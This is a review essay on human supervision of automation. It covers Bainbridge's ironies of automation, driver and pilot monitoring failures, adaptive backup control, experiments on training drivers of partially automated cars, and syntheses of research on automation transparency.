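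Such a delay may be worth accepting for a landing order but not for emergency braking. Antilock brakes surprised some drivers, but a designer who insisted on familiar behaviour would have given up a useful safety system. In that case it makes more sense to teach drivers what to expect. The argument for changing the design is strongest when the surprising behaviour brings little benefit. On the MD-88, for example, the autopilot can cancel a level-off because of when the pilot turns a wheel, and the pilot gains nothing from this.

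Operators also differ in what they expect. A change that helps newcomers can confuse people who have spent years learning the old behaviour. Designers therefore have more freedom to change a system's behaviour before it goes into service.

Familiar behaviour can also hide a failure, as it did on the China Airlines 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The crew needed the autopilot's behaviour to change visibly when something was wrong, and making it more predictable would not have done that. It could, for example, have let the aircraft drift slightly or handed back control while there was still time to find the cause.

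## The case for not relying on the operator to notice errors

Training, better displays and more predictable behaviour all depend on the operator noticing an error. Some operators will miss a rare error however well informed they are. If a million cars each had one silent failure a year and 99% of drivers responded in time, 10,000 drivers a year would still fail to do so. Supporters of a fourth remedy therefore want systems that stay safe even when nobody notices the error. Victor and colleagues concluded from Volvo's test-track experiments that drivers cannot always be the fallback. In its safety assessment of the 737 MAX, Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would respond at once.

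### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, makes the classic version of this argument. She argued that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but leave the operator with whatever they cannot work out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

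An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only been watching may control the plant like a beginner. When the readings then swing up and down, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong.

An operator responding to an alarm also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time to do this when an alarm sounds. Bainbridge reported a concern that early automated plants were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

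Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for an operator to monitor a computer that makes decisions faster, and from more data, than a person can. Even with perfect concentration, the operator could not check every decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the designers chose a computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator's judgement is a poor check on it.

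These problems grow as automation improves, because the operator gets less practice and has less reason to expect a failure. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* calls this the automation conundrum. Better automation can still improve safety, but by less than the drop in failures suggests. Suppose a fleet of cars has 100 failures a year and drivers miss 10 of them. If engineers cut the failures to 10 and drivers, now less watchful, miss half, 5 go unnoticed. Failures have fallen by 90%, but missed failures have fallen by only 50%.

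### What gets worse with more automation

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested this argument with a meta-analysis that combined the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. In a hospital, for example, a system with little automation might only draw attention to a patient's symptoms. As automation increases, the system might also diagnose the illness, then recommend a treatment, and finally give the drug.

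Many of the experiments did not report how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of +1 means more automation always went with a higher score, and −1 means it always went with a lower one.

| What the experiments measured | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
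| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 |
| Operators' awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by operators | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve performance while it worked and worsen performance after it failed. The correlations measure how consistent this pattern was, but not how many seconds operators lost. Only nine experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and more automation made it worse in five of them.

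Onnasch and colleagues placed the critical boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that chooses what to do. They suggested that people who still choose the action themselves stay more aware of the situation. Among the experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But only two of them measured that performance, both by members of the same Berlin group, so the evidence for this exact boundary is limited.

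A later experiment supports it. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students direct simulated air traffic for an hour and a half. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to move one. For the others, it resolved conflicts by itself. In both groups it missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts. Students who had been making the decisions resolved the missed conflicts faster. However, the automation failed on one in five conflicts, so the students had far more reason to stay alert than most operators do.

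Designers could therefore stop at highlighting, but slides from a National Academies event point out that less automation also brings smaller benefits.

The pattern may not hold for professionals doing realistic work. In 2020, Jamieson and Skraaning reported an experiment in which nuclear power plant operators dealt with a stuck valve in a full-scale control room simulator, using four degrees of automation. The degree of automation had no reliable effect on response time or performance, although the operators said more automation made the work harder. Critics objected that the sample was small and questioned how the experiment had measured awareness. A reanalysis with two more scenarios again found no reliable effect on response time or performance. Professional training may protect operators from some of the problems that appear in experiments with students.

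Most drivers have no such training. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 19 studies on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. Mental workload did not differ significantly between manual and partially automated driving, but drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when the automation was on.

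These results suggest that drivers freed from steering often use their spare attention for something other than looking for hazards. The results do not show how many failures the drivers would have missed, because the meta-analysis covered workload, glances and other activities rather than responses to errors.

### Systems that handle their own failures

Bainbridge's alternatives depend on how quickly a failure becomes dangerous and whether the system can simply stop. She recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. An operator has time to work out what is happening if the process can safely run on for several minutes, but only an automatic response is fast enough if it becomes dangerous within seconds. She wrote that nobody should build the process if designers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

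An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so its automation has to keep it stable. A car can stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger.

A system can only handle a failure that something has detected. A separate monitor can detect the failure and either raise an alarm or trigger a shutdown. Bainbridge wanted automation to monitor for unusual changes, which could expose faults that a controller is masking, as one did on the China Airlines 747. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously rather than get gradually worse.

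An automatic monitor's value depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the system it checks. Suppose a car's automation fails once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one failure in a hundred. If the two fail independently, an undetected failure happens only once in a million hours. But if both rely on cameras and the failures happen in fog, the monitor may miss nearly all of them.

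False alarms are another problem. If the same monitor raises one false alarm every 1,000 hours, the driver gets about ten false alarms for each real one. An operator may learn to ignore such a monitor. If the monitor can stop the car by itself, it will make about ten needless stops for each necessary one. In a large plant, one fault can set off so many alarms that they confuse the operator. Bainbridge therefore recommended automatic alarm analysis, and even "alarms on alarms" for rare events.

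### Letting the person drive

In another alternative, the person drives and the automation takes over only when needed. The driver then stays in practice and has a reason to watch the road. According to Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Wickens and Kessel found that people noticed failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one.

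In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) tested reversed roles in a desktop driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. They assigned 91 students to seven groups and analysed the results of 89. Each student drove for less than three minutes while also doing a memory task on a laptop to one side. A fallen tree blocked the road after about one minute and a stalled motorcycle after about two, and the automation could detect neither. At the automated car's speed, students had about 5 seconds to respond to the tree and 2 to the motorcycle.

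Two groups supervised a car that steered and controlled its own speed, one with their hands off the wheel and one with a hand on it. A third group drove without automation. The other four drove with a backup that tracked their eyes. In two of these groups, the backup took over whenever the driver looked away for too long, then slowed the car and kept it in its lane. In the other two, it took over only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. The dashboard showed half of the students with each type of backup when it was active, and the other half believed they were driving an ordinary car.

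| | Supervising, hands off | Supervising, hand on | Driving with backup | Driving without automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the drive spent distracted | 76% | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| No response to the tree | 10 of 13 | 2 of 13 | Not measured in the same way | Not measured in the same way |
| No response to the motorcycle | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 | Not measured in the same way | Not measured in the same way |

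Supervisors failed to respond in 16 of 52 encounters with an obstacle (31%), while drivers with the backup failed to notice or try to avoid the obstacle in only 3 of 102 (3%). This gap is less certain than it looks, because the researchers counted supervisors' responses from steering and braking records, whereas an experimenter judged by eye whether drivers with the backup had noticed the obstacle. The evidence that people paid more attention when driving is stronger, because an eye tracker measured distraction in the same way for everyone.

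The collisions make the backup look much less promising. Drivers with the backup hit the obstacle in 45 of 102 encounters, while those driving without automation, who had the same distracting task, never did. Cabrall and colleagues attribute 37 of the 45 to flaws in the experimental system. In 18 cases, it failed to switch control as intended. In the other 19, the driver tried to avoid the obstacle but could not regain control from the automation.

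Those 19 collisions point to a problem that any backup has to solve. Because of a programming mistake, the system treated drivers as attentive again only after they had looked at the road for 4 seconds, twice as long as the researchers had intended. A driver who looked up 2 seconds before reaching the motorcycle could see it and still be unable to steer around it. Even the intended 2 seconds would have used up all the available time. A real car would need to let the driver override the backup immediately, but then a distracted driver could also override it by accident.

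Drivers preferred the less intrusive backup, but it also had more collisions. This version considered the road as well as the driver's eyes and controlled the car for 17% of the drive, compared with 56% for the version that considered only the eyes. Among drivers who could see when the backup was active, satisfaction was 6.3 out of 10 with the less intrusive version and 3.9 with the other. The researchers concluded that the less intrusive version reduced needless interventions without harming safety, because time spent off the road and drivers' own safety ratings were no worse. However, 33 of the 45 collisions happened while that version was in use. Technical faults may explain part of the difference, but the experiment does not show that the less intrusive version is equally safe.

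Showing drivers that the backup was active made no clear difference. Hiding it might stop drivers from relying on it, but a trip of less than three minutes gives them little time to begin to rely on it. Car owners would also learn about the backup from advertising or other drivers.

### Errors that nobody foresaw

The main objection to this remedy is that people catch errors the designers never thought of. Strauch argues that operators must stay involved because complex designs can contain flaws that nobody has recognised. The second officer who spotted the fuel leak, for example, noticed a problem that the autopilot was masking.

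An automatic monitor can miss such problems because it checks only what its designers programmed it to check. It can also break down, and an operator who has come to depend on it may not notice. If a second monitor is added to watch the first, the second can also fail unnoticed.

Supporters can reply that designers can keep the operator without making safety depend on what the operator notices. Some automatic protections also work against errors that nobody predicted. For example, automatic braking before a collision helps whether the cause is a sensor fault, a software error or a distracted driver, as long as the car can detect the obstacle.

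This reply does not cover an error that gets past every automatic protection. The operator is then the last defence and needs the practice that automation tends to take away. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator where that is impossible. Reversed roles would give operators constant practice, which is a strong reason to keep developing this approach despite the Delft collisions.

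### What counts as a failure

A monitor needs a definition of failure, and researchers disagree on one. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that researchers have defined the term too narrowly or too broadly, so it is unclear which failures can properly test predictions about human performance. They use three aviation events to challenge the narrow definition.

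Their classification includes cases in which the automation stops working or malfunctions, and cases in which it works as designed but still causes trouble. For example, it may hide a broken component by compensating for it, operate in conditions it was not built for, or enter a mode the operator does not know about.

The published responses disagree about what counts as an automation failure. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), argues that human factors specialists should mainly specify how the interface shows the crew what the automation is doing, whether or not the automation has failed. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, propose a complementary classification based on a theory of skills, rules and knowledge. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*,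 places failures in a wider system of many people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, sees benefits in using several definitions and warns that the concept becomes less useful as the system is defined more broadly.

In another response, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 driving studies and found only two that used what Skraaning and Jamieson call systemic failures, such as automation that hides a broken component. There is therefore little experimental evidence on how well drivers notice such failures, or how much a monitor would help.

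On the MD-88 that climbed through its assigned altitude, the altitude warning worked because it compared the aircraft's altitude with the one the captain had selected. A monitor that checked only for broken parts would have found nothing wrong, because the autopilot was following its rules. Designers can catch more kinds of failure by monitoring results, but the warning may come only after the system has started to go wrong.

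## Do training and instructions make operators intervene sooner?

Supporters of training predict that operators who know a system's limits will step in sooner when it reaches those limits. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on driving automation.

Each of them supervised a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes on a rural test track near Gothenburg. The Volvo followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h, steering and keeping its distance almost perfectly. Then the car in front swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. The driver had about three seconds, or roughly 60 metres, to react. The obstacle had been briefly visible some seconds earlier, before the car in front hid it again.

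The researchers ran three experiments, with more instruction in each:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30 | 16 | 60 |
| Instruction | A few sentences asking them to supervise a car designed to drive itself for the whole trip | A two-page manual on the driver's responsibility and the car's limits | A half-hour class, with videos, which said that the car does not detect objects on the road |
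| Reminders | None | To watch the road | To watch the road and, for half of the drivers, to hold the wheel |
| Did the car brake for the obstacle? | Yes | No | No |
| Crashes | None | 5 of 16 | 16 of 60 |

When the car did not brake, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. Most drivers in the third experiment had taken the class between a day and two weeks earlier, so they had recently heard that the car would not react to such an object.

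The reminders kept drivers from looking away for long. Without them, 11 of 30 drivers looked away or closed their eyes for more than 8 seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. No driver who received them in the second experiment looked away for that long. But reminders to hold the wheel did not prevent crashes. In the third experiment, 9 of 30 drivers crashed with these reminders and 7 of 30 crashed without them.

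### Seeing the obstacle and expecting the car to react

After the event, drivers rated how far they had trusted the car to handle it, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Those who crashed gave an average rating of 6.2, compared with 3.8 among those who avoided the obstacle. One driver who crashed explained, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag." Of the 16 who crashed after the class, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers were watching the road but wrongly predicted what the car would do.

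Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, went back to the videos of the same 76 drivers and timed each step of their response. They compared the 46 drivers who reported high trust with the 26 who reported low trust, leaving out four in the middle:

| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| First visible sign of surprise | 7.6 seconds before the obstacle | 7.3 seconds before |
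| Hands on the wheel, if not already there | 1.2 seconds before | 2.4 seconds before |
| Start of steering | 1.1 seconds before | 1.9 seconds before |
| Crashed | 21 of 46 | 0 of 26 |

The times are medians. Both groups showed surprise at about the same point, but the high-trust drivers began to steer 0.8 seconds closer to the obstacle, which is about 16 metres at 70 km/h. Most of the difference therefore arose after the drivers had noticed something unusual, which is consistent with the high-trust drivers waiting for the car to deal with it.

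Drivers' responses to different obstacles are further evidence that noticing and acting are separate. In the third experiment, drivers showed surprise at the inflatable car two seconds sooner than at the smaller rubbish bag, but they did not steer significantly sooner. Eight of 30 drivers hit each type of obstacle. The earlier surprise would not have shown up in steering times, and timing only surprise would have suggested a safety benefit that did not appear.

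Inattention still played some part. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed had glanced away from the road in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. Across the second and third experiments, 10 of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the obstacle before the car in front swerved. Video showed that their eyes were on the road ahead when the obstacle first became visible. Victor and colleagues acknowledge that these drivers may have looked at the obstacle without taking it in, but consider a wrong prediction more likely.

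Among the high-trust drivers, those who crashed also tended to show surprise later than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant after Pipkorn and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. This difference may explain why about half of the high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle even though many of them had also expected the car to act.

Another weakness of the trust ratings is that drivers gave them after hitting or missing the obstacle. Someone who has just driven into a rubbish bag may report high trust because it explains why they did nothing. The division into high and low trust depends on drivers' memory, although the timing of the steering does not. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore describe the link between trust and late responses as an association, not as proof that trust caused the delay.

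### The missing untrained group

These experiments show that a class and a manual were not enough to prevent crashes. Instruction may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how many untrained drivers would have crashed. The drivers with the least instruction were in the first experiment, where the car braked by itself. Only one of those 30 drivers steered before the car braked, but some of the others might have acted if it had not.

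After the class, 27% of drivers hit the obstacle, but the results don't show whether the class prevented any crashes. It would have prevented almost half of them if half of untrained drivers would have hit the obstacle, but none if only 27% would have.

The closest available comparison of the manual and the class is across two experiments. In the second experiment, 5 of 16 drivers hit the rubbish bag after reading the manual, and in the third, 4 of 15 hit it after taking the class. Neither group was reminded to hold the wheel. The groups are far too small to show that the class added nothing. Even if only one of the 15 had hit the bag, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

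The setting may also have encouraged drivers to wait. A safety driver and another staff member were in the car, there was no other traffic, and a rubbish bag or an inflatable car can do little harm. Some drivers said afterwards that this was a controlled test and that hitting the obstacle would probably not have been dangerous. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people do. The 28% is therefore a poor estimate of how often drivers would crash on a real road.

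Still, the class was longer and more specific than anything most car buyers receive. The car then made no mistakes for half an hour, apart from a deliberate drift out of lane in the second experiment. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust gained from this experience may have overridden what drivers had learned in class. That would fit the results, but testing it would require comparing drivers who met the obstacle after 2 minutes with others who met it after 30.

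### Telling drivers that the car is better or worse than it is

Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, separated the effect of what drivers were told from the effect of what the car could do. Their study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration used an Infiniti Q50 with modified steering automation. In the better setting, the car stayed in the centre of its lane and handled most curves, while in the worse setting it wandered between the lane markings and needed help on curves.

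The 96 drivers watched a video about the car and then heard a similar description from an experimenter. Half were told that they would "likely need to intervene" while the steering automation was on, and half that they might need to "in rare circumstances". In each group, some drove the better version of the car and others the worse, so the description was wrong for about half of the drivers.

The participants drove for about 45 minutes on public roads and then at 40 mph on a test track, where they also had to text or watch videos on some laps. On the seventh lap, either the car drifted over the edge of its lane or a vehicle ahead swerved aside to reveal another that had slowed to 20 mph. The car gave no alert in either case.

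Drivers who had heard the better description were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, whichever version of the car they drove. On public roads, their odds of having their hands off for most of a 15-second sample were about three times those of the other drivers. The difference was similar just before the surprise on the track. Both results were barely statistically significant, with confidence intervals that began at 1.0 (no difference). Across the other laps, the description had no significant effect on hand position.

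The description also had no significant effect on how long drivers took to resolve the surprise event. Russell and colleagues did not report how large the difference was or what difference their sample could have detected. Another of their results allows a rough estimate. Drivers resolved the drift in about half the time that they took with the slow vehicle, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 0.7. That comparison set 48 drivers against 48, as did the comparison between the two descriptions, so the uncertainty should be similar. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error is

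*(ln 0.7 − ln 0.4) / 3.92 ≈ 0.14*

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.4, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.5. If one group typically took 3 seconds, the other would have had to take about 4.5. The study could therefore easily have missed a delay of one second, in which a car at 40 mph travels 18 metres. The published interval is rounded, so the true threshold could be somewhat higher or lower.

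Resolution time was also a poor measure of detection. In the slow-vehicle event, it ended when the driver released the brake or when the adaptive cruise control had slowed the car enough, so if the driver did nothing, it could depend only on the car. Several drivers did not brake and later said they had wanted to "see what the car would do". The cruise control could handle this event, so waiting was not necessarily a mistake.

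The two descriptions also differed only in what they said about steering, so neither gave drivers more reason than the other to expect trouble from the cruise control. Only the 48 drivers whose car drifted faced a failure related to the difference in training, and all 96 drivers had received some training. The study is reasonable evidence that a few sentences can change how drivers hold the wheel, but weak evidence that training leaves response times unchanged.

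### Too little time for training to help

Loeb, Vo-Phamhi and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle Automation Emergency Scenario*, tested 60 drivers (teenagers, adults and people over 65) in a simulator. The simulated Level 2 car reached the limits of its automation on a curve and, 2.2 seconds before it would have crashed, signalled the driver to take over. Only 12% of the drivers had their hands on the wheel at that moment, and 64% had a foot close to the pedals. Everyone who reacted within 0.65 seconds avoided the crash, and everyone who took longer than 0.9 seconds crashed.

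The simulator company FAAC adds in its summary, *Exploring Driver Disengagement During AV/ADAS Operation*, that drivers were told immediately before driving about the system's limits and their own responsibility for avoiding crashes. Even so, 53% crashed, including almost all of those over 65. FAAC takes this as evidence that simple education will not be enough. In *Human Factors and Emergency Autonomous Vehicle Takeover* (2021), written for CHOP's Center for Injury Research and Prevention, Loeb suggests instead that drivers may need additional training.

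The experiment cannot show which of these views is right, because it had no untrained group. Unlike in the Volvo experiments, the car alerted drivers to take over. Loeb and her colleagues measured reaction times from that alert, so they tested how fast people respond to an alert rather than how soon they notice a failure that comes without one.

Wang (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that drivers who have stopped following the road need at least 5 seconds' warning to take over safely. With 2.2 seconds, there is little a driver could do better after the alert, so training could mainly have helped beforehand, by persuading drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and a foot near the brake. The instructions given just before this drive evidently did not persuade most of them to hold the wheel.

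### Recent training trials

DeGuzman and Donmez (2024), in *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system*, included an untrained group, which the earlier studies lacked. Drivers used a simulator with driver assistance and an attention monitoring system. One group learned about the limits of the driver assistance, another learned mainly about the driver's responsibility, and a third received no training. Some events required the driver to act and others did not, and the training had covered only some of these events.

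Drivers taught about limits took over more slowly than untrained drivers. Drivers taught about responsibility took over faster than those taught about limits, but DeGuzman and Donmez do not report that this group was faster than the untrained drivers. The drivers taught about responsibility also took fewer long glances at a side task than either of the other groups when nothing on the road hinted at a coming event, and they spent more time looking at the cues that preceded events the training had covered.

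This seriously weakens the case that a list of limits makes drivers take over faster. Drivers who have learned such a list may be slower because they stop to check whether the situation is on it, but the results do not establish this. A slower takeover is also not always worse, since some of the events required no action and a driver could use the extra time to decide correctly not to intervene.

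Training that lists a system's limits may also put people off using it. In interviews for a doctoral thesis, DeGuzman (2023) found signs that such training made people who had never used driver assistance less interested in trying it. In Beggiato and Krems's experiment, by contrast, drivers who had received a correct description of the system came to trust and accept it more as they used it. The two results may be compatible if a warning discourages people at first and experience then reassures them.

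*Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2025) compared different kinds of training in two experiments. In one kind, people operated the systems themselves on a closed course. Participants answered questions about the systems before and after training and then drove in a simulator. Their knowledge improved, but the experiments found no evidence that they made better decisions when they needed to intervene, so testing drivers' knowledge is a poor substitute for testing what they do.

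Young or inexperienced drivers may need to learn both the limits of the automation and how to recognise hazards on the road. Wang (2024) studied novice drivers in Level 2 cars and recommends teaching both. A novice may know that the car cannot detect a certain hazard but fail to spot that hazard in time.

Training also can't help people who skip it. *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) studied people driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E with partial automation on a 107-mile route. Training was available, but nobody was told to use it. Half of the drivers could watch a video while parked, and the other half could play short interactive messages at set points on the route. Everyone also had a flip-book on the passenger seat. This is closer to what a car buyer experiences than a compulsory class is, but because every driver had some material available,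 the study compares forms of training and has no group without access to any.

Owner's manuals are not a dependable alternative. Chengxin Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed manuals from several carmakers and found inconsistent descriptions of adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. A driver who has carefully read one manual may therefore have wrong expectations of these systems in another car.

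### Hearing about a failure and experiencing one

After the surprise event in the US agency's study, drivers' odds of having their hands off the wheel for most of a sample fell by about half. They also looked away from the road less, especially during the video task, when the share of time they spent looking away fell by 8 percentage points. Both changes occurred whichever description the drivers had heard, even though the experimenters had told them that no further surprise was planned.

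The drivers became more watchful after the failure, but their ratings of trust in the steering automation did not fall significantly, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the change. Russell and colleagues did not stage a second failure, so the study does not show whether drivers would have responded sooner to one. They also had no group that drove the same laps without the first failure, so it may not have caused all of the change.

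In the second Volvo experiment, drivers faced two problems. After 15 minutes the car drifted into the next lane, and 6 of 16 drivers did not steer it back. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the rubbish bag. The first problem had evidently not prepared all of them for the second.

However, the drift was a poor way to teach drivers that they need to intervene. If the driver did nothing, the car returned to its lane by itself after 8 to 18 seconds, so drivers who waited may have learned that the car corrects its own mistakes. Practice with failures would teach something different if the car continued towards the obstacle until the driver acted.

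The two problems also differed, since one involved steering and the other an obstacle that the car did not detect. In the Berlin experiments by Bahner and colleagues, practice helped people to notice missed faults but not to reject a wrong diagnosis. The Volvo result fits that pattern but adds little evidence for it, because the study had only 16 drivers and no comparison group. There is better evidence for practising with failures than for being told about them, but most of it comes from students working with a simulated life support system rather than from drivers.

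### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would randomly assign drivers to no training, a description of the system's limits, or practice with failures in which the car does not rescue them. All the groups would use the same car and receive the same reminders. They would then drive without a failure for long enough to build up trust, preferably over several weeks so that the trial also measured how much of the training they forgot.

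Each driver would then meet one silent failure that required action. Half of each group would meet a kind of failure that the training had covered, and the other half a new kind. The researchers would record the first glance, the first sign of surprise, the start of steering or braking, and whether the driver crashed. They would also include situations that looked dangerous but the car could handle, to test whether training merely made people intervene more often.

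Such a trial would have to be much larger than those so far. If 28% of untrained drivers would crash and training halved this to 14%, the trial would need about 130 drivers in each group, or nearly 400 for three groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The third Volvo experiment had 15 drivers for each combination of obstacle and reminder. Measuring the benefit separately for familiar and new failures would require about twice as many drivers, which is probably practical only in simulators.

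## Does transparency make error detection faster?

Unlike a training class, a display can inform the operator while the system is failing. It is less clear whether operators use that information to catch errors sooner. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on transparency, but three attempts to combine the results reached different conclusions.

### Three syntheses, three answers

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, covers 17 experiments and describes a generally favourable trend. In several experiments, people with more transparent systems were better at accepting correct proposals and rejecting wrong ones. Only two found that transparency increased mental workload. The reviewers recorded only whether each outcome improved, worsened or showed no effect, because some experiments reported too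 few statistics to calculate an average benefit.

*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) calculated the average benefits of transparency. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) summarise these as a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, but later call the accuracy benefit small to medium. Its size is therefore unclear from their summary, even though Wickens co-wrote both papers.

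The least favourable answer comes from Rajabiyazdi's 2023 University of Toronto dissertation, *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*. It counts 81 studies in Sargent and colleagues' analysis and identifies 46 experiments that met its own criteria, which included random assignment. Thirty of these 46 measured task performance. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* reports that an analysis of ten comparable studies could not establish that transparency improves performance on average. Ten studies can easily be too few to reveal a modest effect, so this result does not show that transparency has none.

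The three syntheses covered different experiments. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir included only peer-reviewed experiments in safety-critical fields with keywords that matched their search, which ended in January 2021. The syntheses also defined transparency differently. According to Pharmer and colleagues, the forms of transparency that Sargent and colleagues identified include raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about the algorithm. Rajabiyazdi's ten-study analysis examined the effect of disclosing exactly one more type of information. An experiment whose fullest display added reasons, predictions and uncertainty together could show a large benefit and still be excluded from that comparison.

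The conclusion also depends on how results are combined. A list of which outcomes improved does not distinguish a small, inconclusive experiment from a large one that found almost no difference. A pooled average avoids this problem by giving precise experiments more weight, but it has to leave out those that report too few numbers. If researchers publish favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones, any synthesis of published work will be too optimistic. Rajabiyazdi lists this risk and the quality of the studies among the things the analysis had not yet assessed.

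Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students judged whether parts of a hydraulic system needed replacing, with advice from a machine learning model. The advice came with a graph of the factors behind it, the model's decision rules, or both. There was no evidence that these explanations improved the students' performance, trust, workload or decisions about when to rely on the advice. With only 24 students, though, the experiment could have missed a benefit.

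### An average benefit and a new system

The effect of transparency in one system may be far from the average, and Rajabiyazdi uses a prediction interval to estimate how far. An engineer deciding whether to add explanations to a ship's display needs to know this range as well as the average effect.

Meta-analyses often express a benefit as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. Suppose ten experiments on transparency give an average benefit of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.12. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.06 to 0.54, so transparency probably helps on average.

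Now suppose that the true benefit also varies between systems, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The range in which the true effect in a new system should fall 95% of the time is

*0.3 ± 2.31 × √(0.3² + 0.12²), or about −0.45 to 1.05*

where 2.31 is the multiplier for ten studies. These numbers are invented, but they show how transparency could help on average and still make performance worse in nearly one new system in five. More experiments would narrow the first interval almost to a point. They would hardly narrow the second, because the systems really do differ.

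The effect can also vary between people who use the same display. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), more transparency helped people who scored higher on a measure of attention use automated advice more accurately, but did not help those who scored lower. An average over both groups would misstate the benefit for each.

### What the experiments timed

None of these averages directly shows whether transparency speeds up error detection. In a typical experiment, such as Mercado and colleagues' with unmanned vehicles, the system recommends a plan and does not act until the participant approves it. But an operator supervising a system that is already acting must first notice that a decision is needed.

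In six of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review, participants only watched an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or a robot that accompanied soldiers. These experiments come closest to an operator's situation during normal operation, but participants never had to intervene. Only one of the six measured participants' performance, and it found no benefit from transparency.

Where the reviewers report faster responses, the participants were mostly judging proposals or steering drones away from hazards. Spotting a hazard in the outside world sooner does not show that an operator would spot a drone's mistake sooner. Experiments in simulated nuclear control rooms come closest to testing detection time, because the operators had to notice and deal with disturbances while the plant was running. But a disturbance can start in a pump or a valve, so it is not necessarily an error of the automation.

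The 17 experiments also provide little evidence about professionals. Twelve used students or other people with no experience of the job, and only four are known to have used people who do it. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

### Two kinds of display in a nuclear control room

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The first two concerned automation that controls individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. Operators can easily overlook this automation because it acts in many places at once, often without notifying them. The researchers made it visible by showing its activity next to the components it controlled. They also added detailed displays, and spoken and written messages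 about what the automation was doing.

In the third experiment, one automated system took over the plant's procedures and carried out a cold start-up by itself. The crew supervised the system and intervened when it was interrupted. Extra displays showed operators which step the system was carrying out, what it had done and would do, and any alerts. Without these displays, operators had to work out the state of the plant from its process readings alone.

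The 2022 review describes the results:

| | Experiments 1 and 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What was automated | Individual components | The procedures for running the plant |
| Where the new information appeared | Largely beside the components | On separate displays |
| Response to disturbances | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Deviations in the plant that operators detected | More | Fewer |
| Workload reported by operators | Lower | No difference |

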